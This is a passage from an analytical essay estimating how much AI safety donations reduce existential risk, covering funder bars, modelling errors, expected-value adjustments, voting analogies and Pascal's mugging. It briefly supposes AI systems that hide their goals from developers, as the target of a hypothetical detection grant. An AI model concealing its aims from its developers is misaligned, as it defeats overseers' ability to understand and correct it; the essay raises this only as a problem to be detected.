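| Pareto microdoom model, mean worker | Effect | 1,900 |

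The bars can't confirm the estimates of effect. Joshua TM, a biosecurity grantmaker, made this point about Zhang's range. Proposing that GiveWell back any charity that saves a life for $500 wouldn't show that such a charity exists.

A bar also describes the least cost-effective project a funder would accept, so most of what it funds should be better. Oliver Habryka, who gave Zhang a figure of $1 billion per basis point, thought existing projects were definitely more cost-effective than that but saw little hope of scaling them up. Simon Skade's answer of $154 million was for the 50-billionth dollar. A bar of 1 to 10 is therefore compatible with current grants achieving 30 or 100, or nothing at all.

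### Where the gap comes from

Most of the estimates of effect for AI safety fall either between about 0.2 and 10 or between about 35 and 2,000. For models with logarithmic returns, one formula explains the difference. If doubling the field removes D basis points and the field has cost C billion dollars so far, the next billion removes them at a rate of

D / (C × ln 2), or about 1.44 × D / C.

Three of the models fit it:

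| Model | D | C | Other adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic microdoom model, 1,100 workers | 120 | 1.65 | None | 105 |
| Resilient foods paper, average inputs | 16 | 3 | × 2.3 for extra recruits | 18 |
| Career calculator, as published | 3.8 | 2.25 | × 0.14 for a junior, replaceable worker | 0.35 |

The highest estimate is 300 times the lowest, mainly because they assume different effects from a doubling. Differences in the cost of the field account for a factor of only 1.4, so better data on salaries and headcounts would do little to settle the disagreement.

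Sempere's figure is high partly because it is an average over past work. Rethink Priorities' figure is low because more money usually buys no safety in its model, whereas on a logarithmic curve it always buys some. The logarithmic microdoom model implies that, starting from 1,100 workers, another $18 billion would remove about 430 basis points of risk. When a user ran Rethink Priorities' large project at around that budget, the project can't have removed more than 40 basis points.

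Funders don't behave as if the highest estimates were right. At 16 microdooms per career, a funder willing to pay $100 million per basis point of risk reduction should be willing to spend $16 million on one ordinary AI safety career, about ten times its assumed cost in the model. The likelier explanation seems to be that few funders believe the estimate, though they may instead be short of good candidates rather than money.

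### Errors in the units

With numbers this small, it's easy to be off by a factor of 100. Sempere mistakenly gave a cost of $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point for Rethink Priorities' project, which looks like the cost per microdoom. If the reduction were 0.5%, or 5,000 microdooms, each would cost exactly that much. The mistake raises the estimate from 3–7.5 basis points per billion dollars to 250–625, which would make one of the more cautious models look like one of the most optimistic.

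The estimate of 100 basis points per $1 billion for institutional reform was also in dispute. The summary of that work suggested that spending $100 million a year for ten years could cut existential risk by about one percentage point. A reader noticed that the underlying model covered a century. Spending at that rate for the whole century would total $10 billion, or $100 billion if each of ten institutions needed that much, which would lower the estimate to one basis point per billion. One of the model's creators replied that it assumed a single commitment of $100 million per institution, so 100 was correct, provided the estimates for each institution were of the right order of magnitude. The team had paid little attention to absolute numbers because it mainly wanted to rank the institutions. The reader still thought the answer quite optimistic.

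The same price can also look sensible or absurd depending on the units. One writer doubted that anyone would ask for $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001% less likely, since that much money could probably do far better. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* pointed out that this equals $3 billion per basis point (0.01%), only three times the top of Zhang's range.

That post also shows how a rough adjustment can decide a comparison. Its source for biological risk implied a cost of about $104,000 per life saved but called that estimate conservative, so the post lowered it a hundredfold, to $1,000. For nuclear war, the post claimed to assume the same tractability but lowered the estimate only tenfold, to $1,250. A hundredfold reduction would have given about $120 and made nuclear war the cheapest cause in the comparison, ahead of AI at $375.

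### Which average to use

Sempere's simulation of technical research can produce three very different estimates, depending on which statistic is reported. The mean cost of $93.8 billion per basis point of risk reduction implies 0.01 basis points per billion dollars, and the median cost of $26.7 million implies 37. The mean number of basis points per billion dollars, which is the figure to use for expected value, is 136.

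The gap between median and mean also distorts comparisons between models. For a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by factors of ten,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The resilient foods paper gives a range of 0.2 to 100 basis points per billion, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If that range is roughly lognormal, σ is about 1.9 and the mean is six times the median, or about 24. Its median of 4 should be compared with Sempere's 37, and its mean of 24 with his 136. Setting the 4 beside the 136 would exaggerate the disagreement about fivefold.

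Grilo's estimate for the climate fund is an extreme case. The fund's own staff guessed that it could prevent a tonne of emissions for somewhere between a hundredth of a cent and $10. Because that range is so wide, the mean effect of 0.64 is about 100 times the median, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the fund prevents emissions at a very low cost. Grilo thought the mean was probably too high. It implies that each dollar prevents more than 2,000 tonnes of emissions, while the fund's own threshold was arguably about one tonne per dollar.

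Expected value depends heavily on the best few per cent of outcomes. Nobody has evidence about those outcomes, so their estimated size depends mostly on the shape of the probability distribution someone chose to fit to a guess.

### Pulling high estimates towards a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should not take such estimates at face value. Suppose a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The new one has the higher average, but most people would sensibly trust the older one more, because three good reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional. A rough calculation is similarly weak evidence that a charity is exceptional.

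His remedy is to begin with a prior, which is what one would expect of such a charity before seeing the calculation, and then combine the two. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²),

where m is the mean of the prior, s its standard deviation, x the estimate and e the standard deviation of its error. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the answer stays to the prior.

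Estimates of existential risk reduction vary by factors of ten, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. A donor might expect AI safety spending to reduce existential risk by about 1 basis point per billion dollars, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and then find a model that estimates 100 basis points per billion.

| Typical error in the model | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
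|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 40 | 68 |
| A factor of 10 | 10 | 38 |
| A factor of 100 | 2.5 | 21 |
| No model at all | 1 | 14 |

Someone who thinks the logarithmic microdoom model could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 should hardly change their median because of it.

Karnofsky went further and argued that, beyond a certain point, a larger claim deserves less money. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in an estimate is as large as the estimate, then a claimed value of X should be adjusted to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. He also criticised people who multiply an optimistic estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, because the right discount depends on how weak the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior, and can be far larger.

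A long reply on the forum LessWrong argued that this doesn't defeat the case for existential risk charity. Karnofsky's example needs an extraordinarily confident prior. On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. A donor with that prior would have had to reject true findings, such as that vaccines in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Strong evidence can also overcome a low prior quickly. The odds against meeting a particular friend in a foreign city may be billions to one, but seeing their face would convince you immediately.

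Lognormal priors are less extreme, and according to the reply, they weaken Karnofsky's conclusion because the mean stays well above the median. In the table, the adjusted mean is 21 even with an error of a factor of 100.

The reply also warned against counting the same scepticism twice. People who make estimates usually reject inputs that seem too good to be true. Sempere, for example, capped the field's achievement at two percentage points because anything much larger seemed implausible to him. A donor who then adjusts Sempere's result towards a sceptical prior may be discounting it for a reason Sempere has already taken into account.

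To show how low the prior would have to be, the reply assumed that an estimate is either right or worthless. Its example came from an early talk by Anna Salamon, who estimated that AI risk research saved eight lives per dollar. (At that rate, a billion dollars would have saved more people than were then alive.) Eight lives per dollar is about 12 cents a life, so AI research would match a charity that saves a life for $1,000 even if the estimate had only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

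The margin is much smaller with newer figures. At the resilient foods paper's median of 4 basis points per billion dollars, saving a living person costs about $305, compared with $5,000 through GiveWell's charities. If that estimate is either right or worthless, it needs about a 6% chance of being right for the work to match those charities. A sceptic could reasonably put the chance lower. Counting future generations would restore much of the margin, but Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, gave up an earlier belief that counting them makes the work astronomically valuable. Grilo argued that preventing extinction makes worlds of almost no value less likely, but that the probability may mostly shift to worlds that are only slightly better.

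Karnofsky replied that he had never thought his adjustment ruled out existential risk charities. He meant it to rule out a charity that makes no strong case for its own impact and relies instead on the size of the stakes. Both sides therefore agree that a donor needs evidence that the work is likely to help, but they disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### Whether agreement counts as evidence

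GiveWell puts much more weight on a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it, because their errors tend to cancel out. A donor might hope the figures between 1 and 10 support each other in this way.

They do so only if their errors are independent. If n estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

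independent ones. Six estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2. Adding more of the same kind could never raise that above 1.25.

Many of the figures between 1 and 10 derive from Zhang's answer in 2021. According to Sempere, Thomas Kwa wrote a private document estimating the value of many kinds of work, and derived its prices by working backwards from Zhang's. *Prioritizing x-risks* divided Zhang's range by the number of people alive and compared the result with estimates of what other causes achieve. Joshua TM objected that this treated a proposed bar as a finding. The post later added the caveat that Zhang had partly been thinking of refuges, which might save humanity from extinction while most people still died.

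Grilo collected six bars to judge the climate fund against. Their median, 2.17, is the midpoint between Habryka's 1 and the 3.33 that Grilo took from Zhang's answer. One of the other four came from an anonymous person who gave a range of 0.1 to 10. Another was derived from Todd's claim by a writer who had called the method wrong.

On 21 September 2022, Zhang added a warning to the original answer that the numbers were off the cuff. Zhang worried that other people would base analyses and large decisions on them, making one guess look like a consensus. Zhang also now leaned towards thinking that reducing existential risk cost more than the range implied. The next day, *How much donations are needed to neutralise the annual x-risk footprint* (Grilo, 2022) used 2.17 basis points per billion dollars as the actual effect of giving to the Long-Term Future Fund. On that basis, the average person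 could cancel out their yearly share of existential risk by donating one dollar. In 2023, another analysis used the median of a similar set of answers, about $1 billion per basis point, as a tentative standard for recommending charities.

Some people did try to avoid counting one opinion twice. When someone in Zhang's discussion mentioned that a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund had privately given similar numbers, a reader asked whether this was Habryka, but it was someone else.

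Estimates can also share inputs. Grilo's footprint calculation and the AI figure in *Prioritizing x-risks* both draw on Toby Ord's guesses of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century and a 10% chance of one from AI. Joshua TM thinks people settled on the 1 in 6 too early and rely on it too heavily, given how speculative it is. He would prefer analysts to redo a calculation from scratch before citing it.

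The estimates that agree most closely tend to be related. Four estimates have more clearly separate structures: Rethink Priorities' large project, the resilient foods paper, Sempere's technical research and the logarithmic microdoom model. Their central figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, from around 1 to 105.

### What has changed since 2021

Most of these figures date from 2021 to 2023, when the field was much smaller. Growth since then should have lowered the effect of the next dollar. Todd guessed in a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks* that once donors had spent tens of billions on existential risk, extra money would do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. Staff growth isn't a further reason to lower the estimate, because the money mostly pays for staff.

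Funders with more money should also be willing to pay more for each basis point of risk reduction, so growth in funding lowers both the minimum effect they require and the estimated effect of their spending, measured in basis points per billion dollars.

Shorter timelines, meaning earlier expected dates for human-level AI, have a mixed effect on the estimates. They usually raise the baseline risk, which raises most of the estimates in proportion. They also leave less time for other people to work on the problem, so each year of work is a larger share of the total. But slow projects may not finish in time. The student behind the career calculator expected to work for 3.6 years before human-level AI arrived. If it came two years sooner, the career would last only 1.6 years, most of it spent learning the job.

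Short timelines favour work that can have an effect quickly. In 2023, one commenter who thought the whole future might depend on the next few years suggested that efforts to slow AI down could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point of risk reduction, or 1,000 basis points per billion dollars. The commenter gave no calculation.

The resilient foods paper shows roughly how these changes combine. Its median of 4 was based on $3 billion of spending and a baseline risk of about 5.4%. If total spending has reached $6 billion and nothing else has changed, the figure falls to 2. A donor who has also raised the baseline to 25%, the median at the February 2026 summit, would multiply that by 4.6 and get about 9. Two donors who accept the same model and spending figures can therefore disagree about whether the next dollar does more good than it did in 2022 if only one of them has raised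 their estimate of the risk from AI.

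## What the figures imply for one grant and for the whole cause

At 1 basis point per billion dollars, a $1 million grant lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. At 10 basis points per billion, it lowers it by 1 in a million. Zhang's funding bar and many of the more cautious estimates of what AI safety spending achieves lie between those two rates. If the reduction is proportional to the money, gifts of other sizes buy:

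| Size of gift | At 1 basis point per billion | At 10 basis points per billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The $10 billion row comes closest to describing the whole cause. It equals more than five years of giving at the 2026 rate, which Manifund puts at about $1.85 billion. Donors who trust a different estimate can scale the table. Under the logarithmic microdoom model's estimate of 105 basis points per billion dollars, $1 million buys about a 1 in 95,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. Under the career calculator's original estimate of 0.35 basis points per billion, the chance is about 1 in 29 million.

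### Diminishing returns

Returns are unlikely to stay constant over $10 billion. On a logarithmic curve, if the field has already spent C and the next dollar lowers the risk at a rate m, then spending X more lowers it by

m × C × ln(1 + X/C).

Suppose the field has spent $3 billion so far and the next dollar reduces existential risk at a rate of 1 basis point per billion dollars. With diminishing returns, a further $10 billion would reduce the risk by 4.4 basis points, or about 1 in 2,300, instead of the 10 basis points it would achieve at a constant rate. If the next dollar achieves ten times as much, the reduction is about 1 in 230. Diminishing returns reduce the effect of a $100 million programme by less than 2%, and that of a $1,000 gift by a negligible amount.

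The estimated effect of a small gift changes if the quoted rate is an average over a large programme. If $10 billion lowers the risk by 10 basis points in total, the average $1,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. Because returns diminish along the same curve, the first $1,000 lowers it by 1 in 4.4 billion and the last by 1 in 19 billion.

Where a gift falls on the curve depends on how much everyone else will give before dangerous AI arrives. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, puts giving to AI safety at $6.84 billion a year under a strict definition. Nearly all of that would come from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, so the forecast could easily be wrong. If it holds, three years of giving at that rate would raise the field's total from $3 billion to about $23.5 billion. If the timing of a gift makes no difference,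 the next dollar would then have about an eighth of the effect it has at $3 billion, and a $1 million grant that seemed to reduce existential risk by 1 in 10 million would reduce it by about 1 in 80 million. An early grant may achieve more than that if it pays to train people whom later grants will employ.

### Four probabilities in one grant

Arguments about AI safety grants often run several probabilities together. Take a hypothetical $1 million grant to a team that wants to build a test for hidden goals, meaning aims that an AI system conceals from its developers. A donor might estimate:

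| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe happens | 10% |
| The team builds a test that works | 40% |
| The grant changes the risk of catastrophe at all | 1% |
| The grant makes the difference between catastrophe and survival | 1 in 10 million |

The 10% is the probability of a catastrophe, so a grant can lower that probability by at most 10 percentage points, and it may not lower it at all.

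The 40% is the figure the donor can check in a few years. The donor gives the grant only a 1% chance of changing the risk, because most of the ways the team could succeed would not affect it. Another funder might have paid for the same work, AI companies might ignore the test, or they might have built a similar one themselves.

If the grant does change the risk, the donor expects it to lower the risk from 10% to 9.999%, which is a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The grant has only a 1% chance of changing the risk, so its overall chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million.

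Nobody will ever observe whether the grant prevented an existential catastrophe. It has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If humanity does survive, the chance that the grant made the difference is 1 in 10 million divided by 90%, or about 1 in 9 million. An advocate who cites a 10% risk and a grantmaker who cites a 40% chance of success can both be right, even though the grant has almost no chance of affecting whether humanity survives.

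### Preventing a catastrophe and causing one

So far the grant can only help. If it can also backfire, there are four possibilities:

- A catastrophe happens with or without the grant. Call the probability of this A.
- A catastrophe happens only if the donor doesn't make the grant, so the grant prevents it. Call this G.
- A catastrophe happens only if the donor does make the grant, so the grant causes it. Call this H.
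- No catastrophe happens either way.

Without the grant the risk is A + G, and with it the risk is A + H. The reduction is therefore

(A + G) − (A + H) = G − H.

The net fall in risk from a grant equals the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. Mueller and Pearl (2022) derived the same relation for medical treatments in *Personalized Decision Making*. In one of their examples, 10% of patients die in both the drug and placebo groups of a trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A doctor, who is in the donor's position here, can't tell which is true from the trial alone.

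The net reduction in risk from a grant can greatly understate how likely the grant is to affect whether a catastrophe happens. For example, a grant that lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million could have a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and no chance of causing one. Another grant with the same expected benefit could have an 11 in 10 million chance of preventing one and a 10 in 10 million chance of causing one. The second grant is 21 times as likely to change the outcome, and nearly half the time it does so for the worse.

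Doctors can sometimes separate the chance that a treatment saves a patient from the chance that it kills them. In another of Mueller and Pearl's examples, a drug raises survival by 28 percentage points among both men and women. Adding data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take it shows that the drug saves 28% of women and harms none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Nobody can collect such data on existential catastrophe. If a donor knows only that the baseline risk is 10% and the net reduction is 1 in 10 million, the chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe could be anything from 1 in 10 million to 10%.

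One way of thinking about chance leads close to the top of that range, absurd as it sounds. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study cases where the outcome remains random even after every cause is in place. They treat the outcome with an action and the outcome without it like two separate rolls of the dice. If a 10% risk of catastrophe is random in this way, the chance of catastrophe without the grant and survival with it is 10% × 90%, or 9%. The chance of the reverse is also about 9%, and the two differ by exactly 1 in 10 million. The same reasoning gives any action, even choosing tea over coffee, a 9% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 9% chance of causing one.

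Watson and Beckers note that almost no treatment is free of harm in this sense, even one that improves the patient's odds, so a rule that limits harm will be stricter than its makers intended. On these figures, a donor who counted every harm five times, as one of the rules in Rethink Priorities' fund does, would have to refuse the grant.

The net reduction in risk is the same under any interpretation of chance, and donors who go by expected value need only that figure. The separate chances of good and harm matter to donors who want to make a difference themselves, or who especially want to avoid causing a disaster. These donors need to specify which kind of randomness they mean before their rule gives a usable answer.

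### A sure small cut and an unlikely larger one

The test for hidden goals has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000. An imaginary project that is certain to lower the risk by 1 in 10 million has the same chance of changing the outcome, because 1% of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 10 million. The objection that the test will probably achieve nothing therefore applies to the imaginary project too, since it will almost certainly leave the outcome unchanged.

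The two projects differ in what a donor can learn from them. Suppose that after spending $1 million, the donor finds out whether the test has lowered the risk, and that if it has, each of the next nine $1 million grants would lower it by a further 1 in 100,000. The donor can then make those nine grants only if the first succeeds. On average this plan costs $1.09 million and lowers the risk by 1 in a million, about nine times as much per dollar as the certain project. The advantage depends on recognising success, and a donor who can see only that companies have adopted the test may not know whether it has made anyone safer.

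A hundred projects that are certain to succeed lower the risk by a total of 1 in 100,000. A hundred projects like the test lower it by the same amount on average, but if they all depend on one theory of how AI systems form goals, there is a 99% chance that they all fail.

### Whether small sums buy small reductions

In the table, $1,000 has a millionth of the effect of $1 billion. In practice, research can't be bought in such small amounts. Suppose an organisation hires one researcher for every $150,000 it raises. Most $1,000 gifts then change nothing, but one in 150 raises the total enough for another hire. A donor who has no idea how much others will give should therefore expect to fund 1/150 of a researcher, which is consistent with the table. But if the donor knows that the organisation is $100,000 short and has no other supporters, they should expect the gift to have no effect.

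Safety itself might arrive all at once. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled problems that people solve completely once they have spent some amount D, with no benefit before that. If everyone knew D, only the money that crossed the line would count. But people often can't guess the difficulty of a research problem to within a factor of ten, and this uncertainty turns the step into a smooth curve. In the simplest version, every doubling between the lowest plausible cost x and the highest plausible cost y is equally likely to contain D. One more dollar, on top of a total of z, then has a chance of

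1 / (z × ln(y/x))

of being the one that solves the problem. This is where logarithmic returns come from in his model.

For a donor, z should be the total that the field will spend anyway before dangerous AI arrives, because a grant that only brings the solution forward by a week, with years to spare, does not reduce the risk. If making AI safe will cost somewhere between $3 billion and $3 trillion, and the field will spend $20 billion before dangerous AI arrives, an extra $1 million has a 1 in 138,000 chance of completing the solution. If leaving the problem unsolved carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the grant has about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of preventing one, or 7 basis points per billion dollars.

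So a threshold is compatible with proportional scaling, as long as the donor's range of uncertainty about its location is much wider than the grant. The 7 basis points depend on illustrative inputs, and the most doubtful is the assumption that $3 trillion would certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems turn out to be impossible. A donor who thinks there is a 95% chance that AI safety either needs no more money or can't be achieved with any amount should divide the figure by 20, which gives a chance of about 1 in 28 million.

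With a threshold, the field can also succeed without any one grant being necessary. If the solution costs $15 billion and the field spends $20 billion, removing any single $1 million grant would not prevent the solution, but removing all the grants would. The whole cause can therefore have a large chance of making the difference even when each grant, judged on its own, has almost none.

A more ordinary reason a grant may matter less than its size suggests is that another funder might have made it anyway. Suppose there is an 80% chance of this for a $1 million grant. If the other funder instead spends the money on an AI safety project half as effective, the original grant keeps 60% of its value, and a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe falls to about 1 in 17 million. If the other funder spends the money on something unrelated, the chance falls to 1 in 50 million.

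Replacement may become more common as new money arrives. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the head of the largest AI safety funder said that newly rich AI donors could give roughly $40 billion if they spent a tenth of their assets each year. That total covers every cause, but if even a small part went to AI safety, a good project would be much less likely to go unfunded. Donations would lose less of their effect if they went to projects that large funders have overlooked or can't fund for legal or political reasons.

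### One vote in an election

A grant can be compared to a vote, because an election also has a threshold whose position nobody knows in advance. A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state polls and forecasts to calculate that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In the closest states, including New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. At 1 basis point of risk reduction per billion dollars, a $1 million grant has about the same chance of preventing a catastrophe as a vote in one of those states had of deciding the election, and a grant of about $167,000 matches the average vote. At 10 basis points per billion, the equivalent grants are about $100,000 and $17,000.

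Toby Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* explains why a vote's chance is seldom much lower than one in the number of voters. Picture the probability of every possible vote share for a candidate as a hill with a single peak. The peak can be on only one side of the 50% mark, so on the other side the hill rises steadily towards the middle. That side must contain at least the underdog's whole chance of winning, p, spread over half of the n possible results. The height in the middle is lowest if the probability is spread evenly, so the chance of a tie is at least

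p / (n/2) = 2p/n.

If the underdog has a 10% chance, one vote has at least a 1 in 5n chance of deciding the election. Recounts barely change this figure. With recounts, one vote slightly alters the odds across a range of close results instead of deciding the election at a single threshold, and these small changes add up to about the same chance.

Other models have produced very different answers. One treats each vote as an independent coin toss with a 50.5% chance of going to the leading candidate. For an election the size of the American one in 2004, this gives a 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ chance that a vote is decisive. If the chance is set to exactly 50%, the same model gives about one in the square root of the number of voters, which is far too high. Both answers assume that each candidate's share is known almost exactly in advance. In 1985, a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian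 state of Victoria, which had 2.46 million voters, yet the 50.5% model makes such a result almost impossible. A donor who claimed to know exactly how much safety research the world needs would make the same mistake, and would conclude that a grant is either nearly decisive or nearly worthless.

The comparison's weak point is its assumption that the probabilities have a single peak. Zach Barnett's *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* relies on a similar assumption. It argues that voting is rational if the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by at least twice the cost of voting, and the chance of a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (Liron and Enoch, 2023) replies that the probabilities sometimes have two peaks with a valley between them. In one of its cases, a candidate is heading for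 52%, but 4% of voters will do whatever a guru tells them. If the guru changes sides, the candidate gets about 48%. A result near 50% is unlikely either way, so a single vote is much less likely to decide the election than Ord's formula implies.

More money for AI safety may well reduce risk only in a limited range of scenarios. If AI systems turn out to be easy to control, the field may have far more money than it needs. If controlling them is extremely hard, or if governments race to build them regardless, philanthropists may be unable to raise enough. The more probability a donor puts on those two cases, the less remains for scenarios in which another million dollars could matter.

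American elections also show why multiplying probabilities can mislead. A Californian might estimate the chance of a tie in California, then multiply it by California's usual chance of deciding the national result. But if heavily Democratic California is tied, the Republicans have almost certainly won easily elsewhere, so its electoral votes make no difference. The test for hidden goals could have the same problem. An AI company that needs a charity to discover that its systems are hiding their goals may also be the kind that would ignore the discovery. The relevant probability for the donor is that companies would act on the test in cases where it is needed, which may be much lower than the probability that they would act on it in general.

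Voters also usually know which candidate their vote helps. Liron and Enoch note that a vote is worth less if the voter is unsure which candidate is better. If the voter is 75% confident, a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election has a net chance of only 1 in 20 million of improving the result. The same discount applies to a grant that might backfire. Election forecasters can also test their models against thousands of past elections, but nobody can test a model of existential catastrophe that way.

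### Whether the outcome is already settled

Some people doubt that any individual could affect humanity's future, because they think the forces that will decide it are too large. In 2024, an AI safety researcher made an extreme version of this claim in an online discussion. The claim was about physical chance, the share of possible futures, differing only in random quantum events, in which humanity survives. The researcher suggested that if humanity is on course to fail, fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁵ of the futures that branch off shortly before the end would turn out well. That is less than 1 in 10²², far smaller than the chance the table gives for even a $1 gift.

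A critic found this hard to reconcile with the researcher's choice of career. If random events over many years can barely shift the outcome, the critic argued, one person's work can barely shift it either, and the researcher would do more good by earning money to buy malaria nets. The critic also thought the world too chaotic for the claim to be true. For example, a war over Taiwan could halt chip production, and many other events could change whether anyone makes AI safe in time.

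The researcher answered that physics could already settle the outcome while people still don't know which way. Someone in a fully deterministic universe who didn't know whether it would live or die would have no reason to give up just because the outcome was fixed. This part of the reply seems right. The last voter to reach a ballot box still has a reason to vote, even though the votes already inside are fixed, because that voter doesn't know the margin. The probabilities in the table likewise describe what a donor should believe given the available evidence, so determinism doesn't reduce them to zero.

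It doesn't justify the claim about 2⁷⁵, however, and another participant used the researcher's own career as a counterexample. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion had the researcher never existed, the same effect as a $1,000 gift at 1 basis point per billion dollars. A random event some 35 years earlier could have led to the birth of a sibling instead, so random events at that time could change humanity's chances by around 1 in 10 billion, which is vastly more than 1 in 2⁷⁵. Random events only ten years ago could have decided whether the researcher lost a week to illness, and one week of a twenty-year career would still change the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion.

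The researcher then conceded much of the point, explaining that the figure applied to people who can already see the catastrophe coming and that the odds are much better for futures that branch off earlier. The researcher still guessed that an Earth already heading for disaster was more than 75 random quantum events away from safety, but agreed that survival was far more likely in some plausible worlds, and that those worlds made working on the problem worthwhile.

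A donor can put this in numbers by dividing possible worlds into those that are doomed whatever anyone does, those that are safe regardless, and those still open. If one world in ten is open, a grant with an overall chance of 1 in 10 million of making the difference must have a chance of 1 in a million in the open worlds. If only one in a thousand is open, it must have a chance of 1 in 10,000 there, which is a lot to expect from $1 million. Most published estimates don't specify what share of worlds is assumed to be open, so a donor who suspects that the outcome is largely settled can't easily tell how far the figures already account for that.

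## Whether probabilities this small are Pascalian

A donor who spends $1 million on a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe will almost certainly change nothing. Sceptics compare such grants to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment based on Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as Christians because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever they give up to do so. One standard answer is that many possible gods might offer infinite rewards for incompatible ways of living, so the rewards cancel out. Pascal's mugging also involves a tiny probability, but its reward is finite, so that answer doesn't apply.

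### Two muggings

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing more than 7 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

Yudkowsky explained that a low probability does not make the threat negligible under a common formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. A few more symbols can describe a vastly larger number of victims, so the size of the threat grows much faster than its probability shrinks. He had no solution, though he said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the stranger. People can dismiss the stranger, but he worried that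 an AI built to reason this way would have no instinct to do so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver it. The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion of them, so the expected gain is

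10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days.

Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

Each step looks reasonable, but together they let anyone who promises a big enough reward take Pascal's money. Pascal could refuse by giving the promise a probability of zero, or one so low that no reward could make up for it, but then hardly any evidence could change his mind. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo illustrated this in 2018 with a mugger who wants $5 to save an astronomical number of lives in another dimension. Suppose a hole opens in the sky, an alien climbs out, and the mugger pulls you through a portal into several days of adventures that fit his story. If you would eventually believe him, the probability you gave him at the start can't have been as low as you thought.

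*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) retells Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret group is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. The story is almost certainly a lie, but with everyone's future at stake, a tiny chance that it is true seems to justify the price. Pascal could reply that the money would do more good at an organisation that works on existential risk, but he would then be accepting the stranger's reasoning and applying it to a better charity.

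### Why a high risk doesn't settle the matter

Advocates often reply that AI risk can't be Pascalian because catastrophe isn't unlikely. The blogger Ozy Brennan argued this after asking people who work in AI safety, for a magazine article, how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them gave a figure like 1 in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live in the future. Brennan's own guess was perhaps 1%, and people reason about probabilities of that size all the time.

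In April 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that this reply concerns the wrong probability. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think he almost certainly can't, but he points out that the number of people affected is larger than the odds against him. When you say this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

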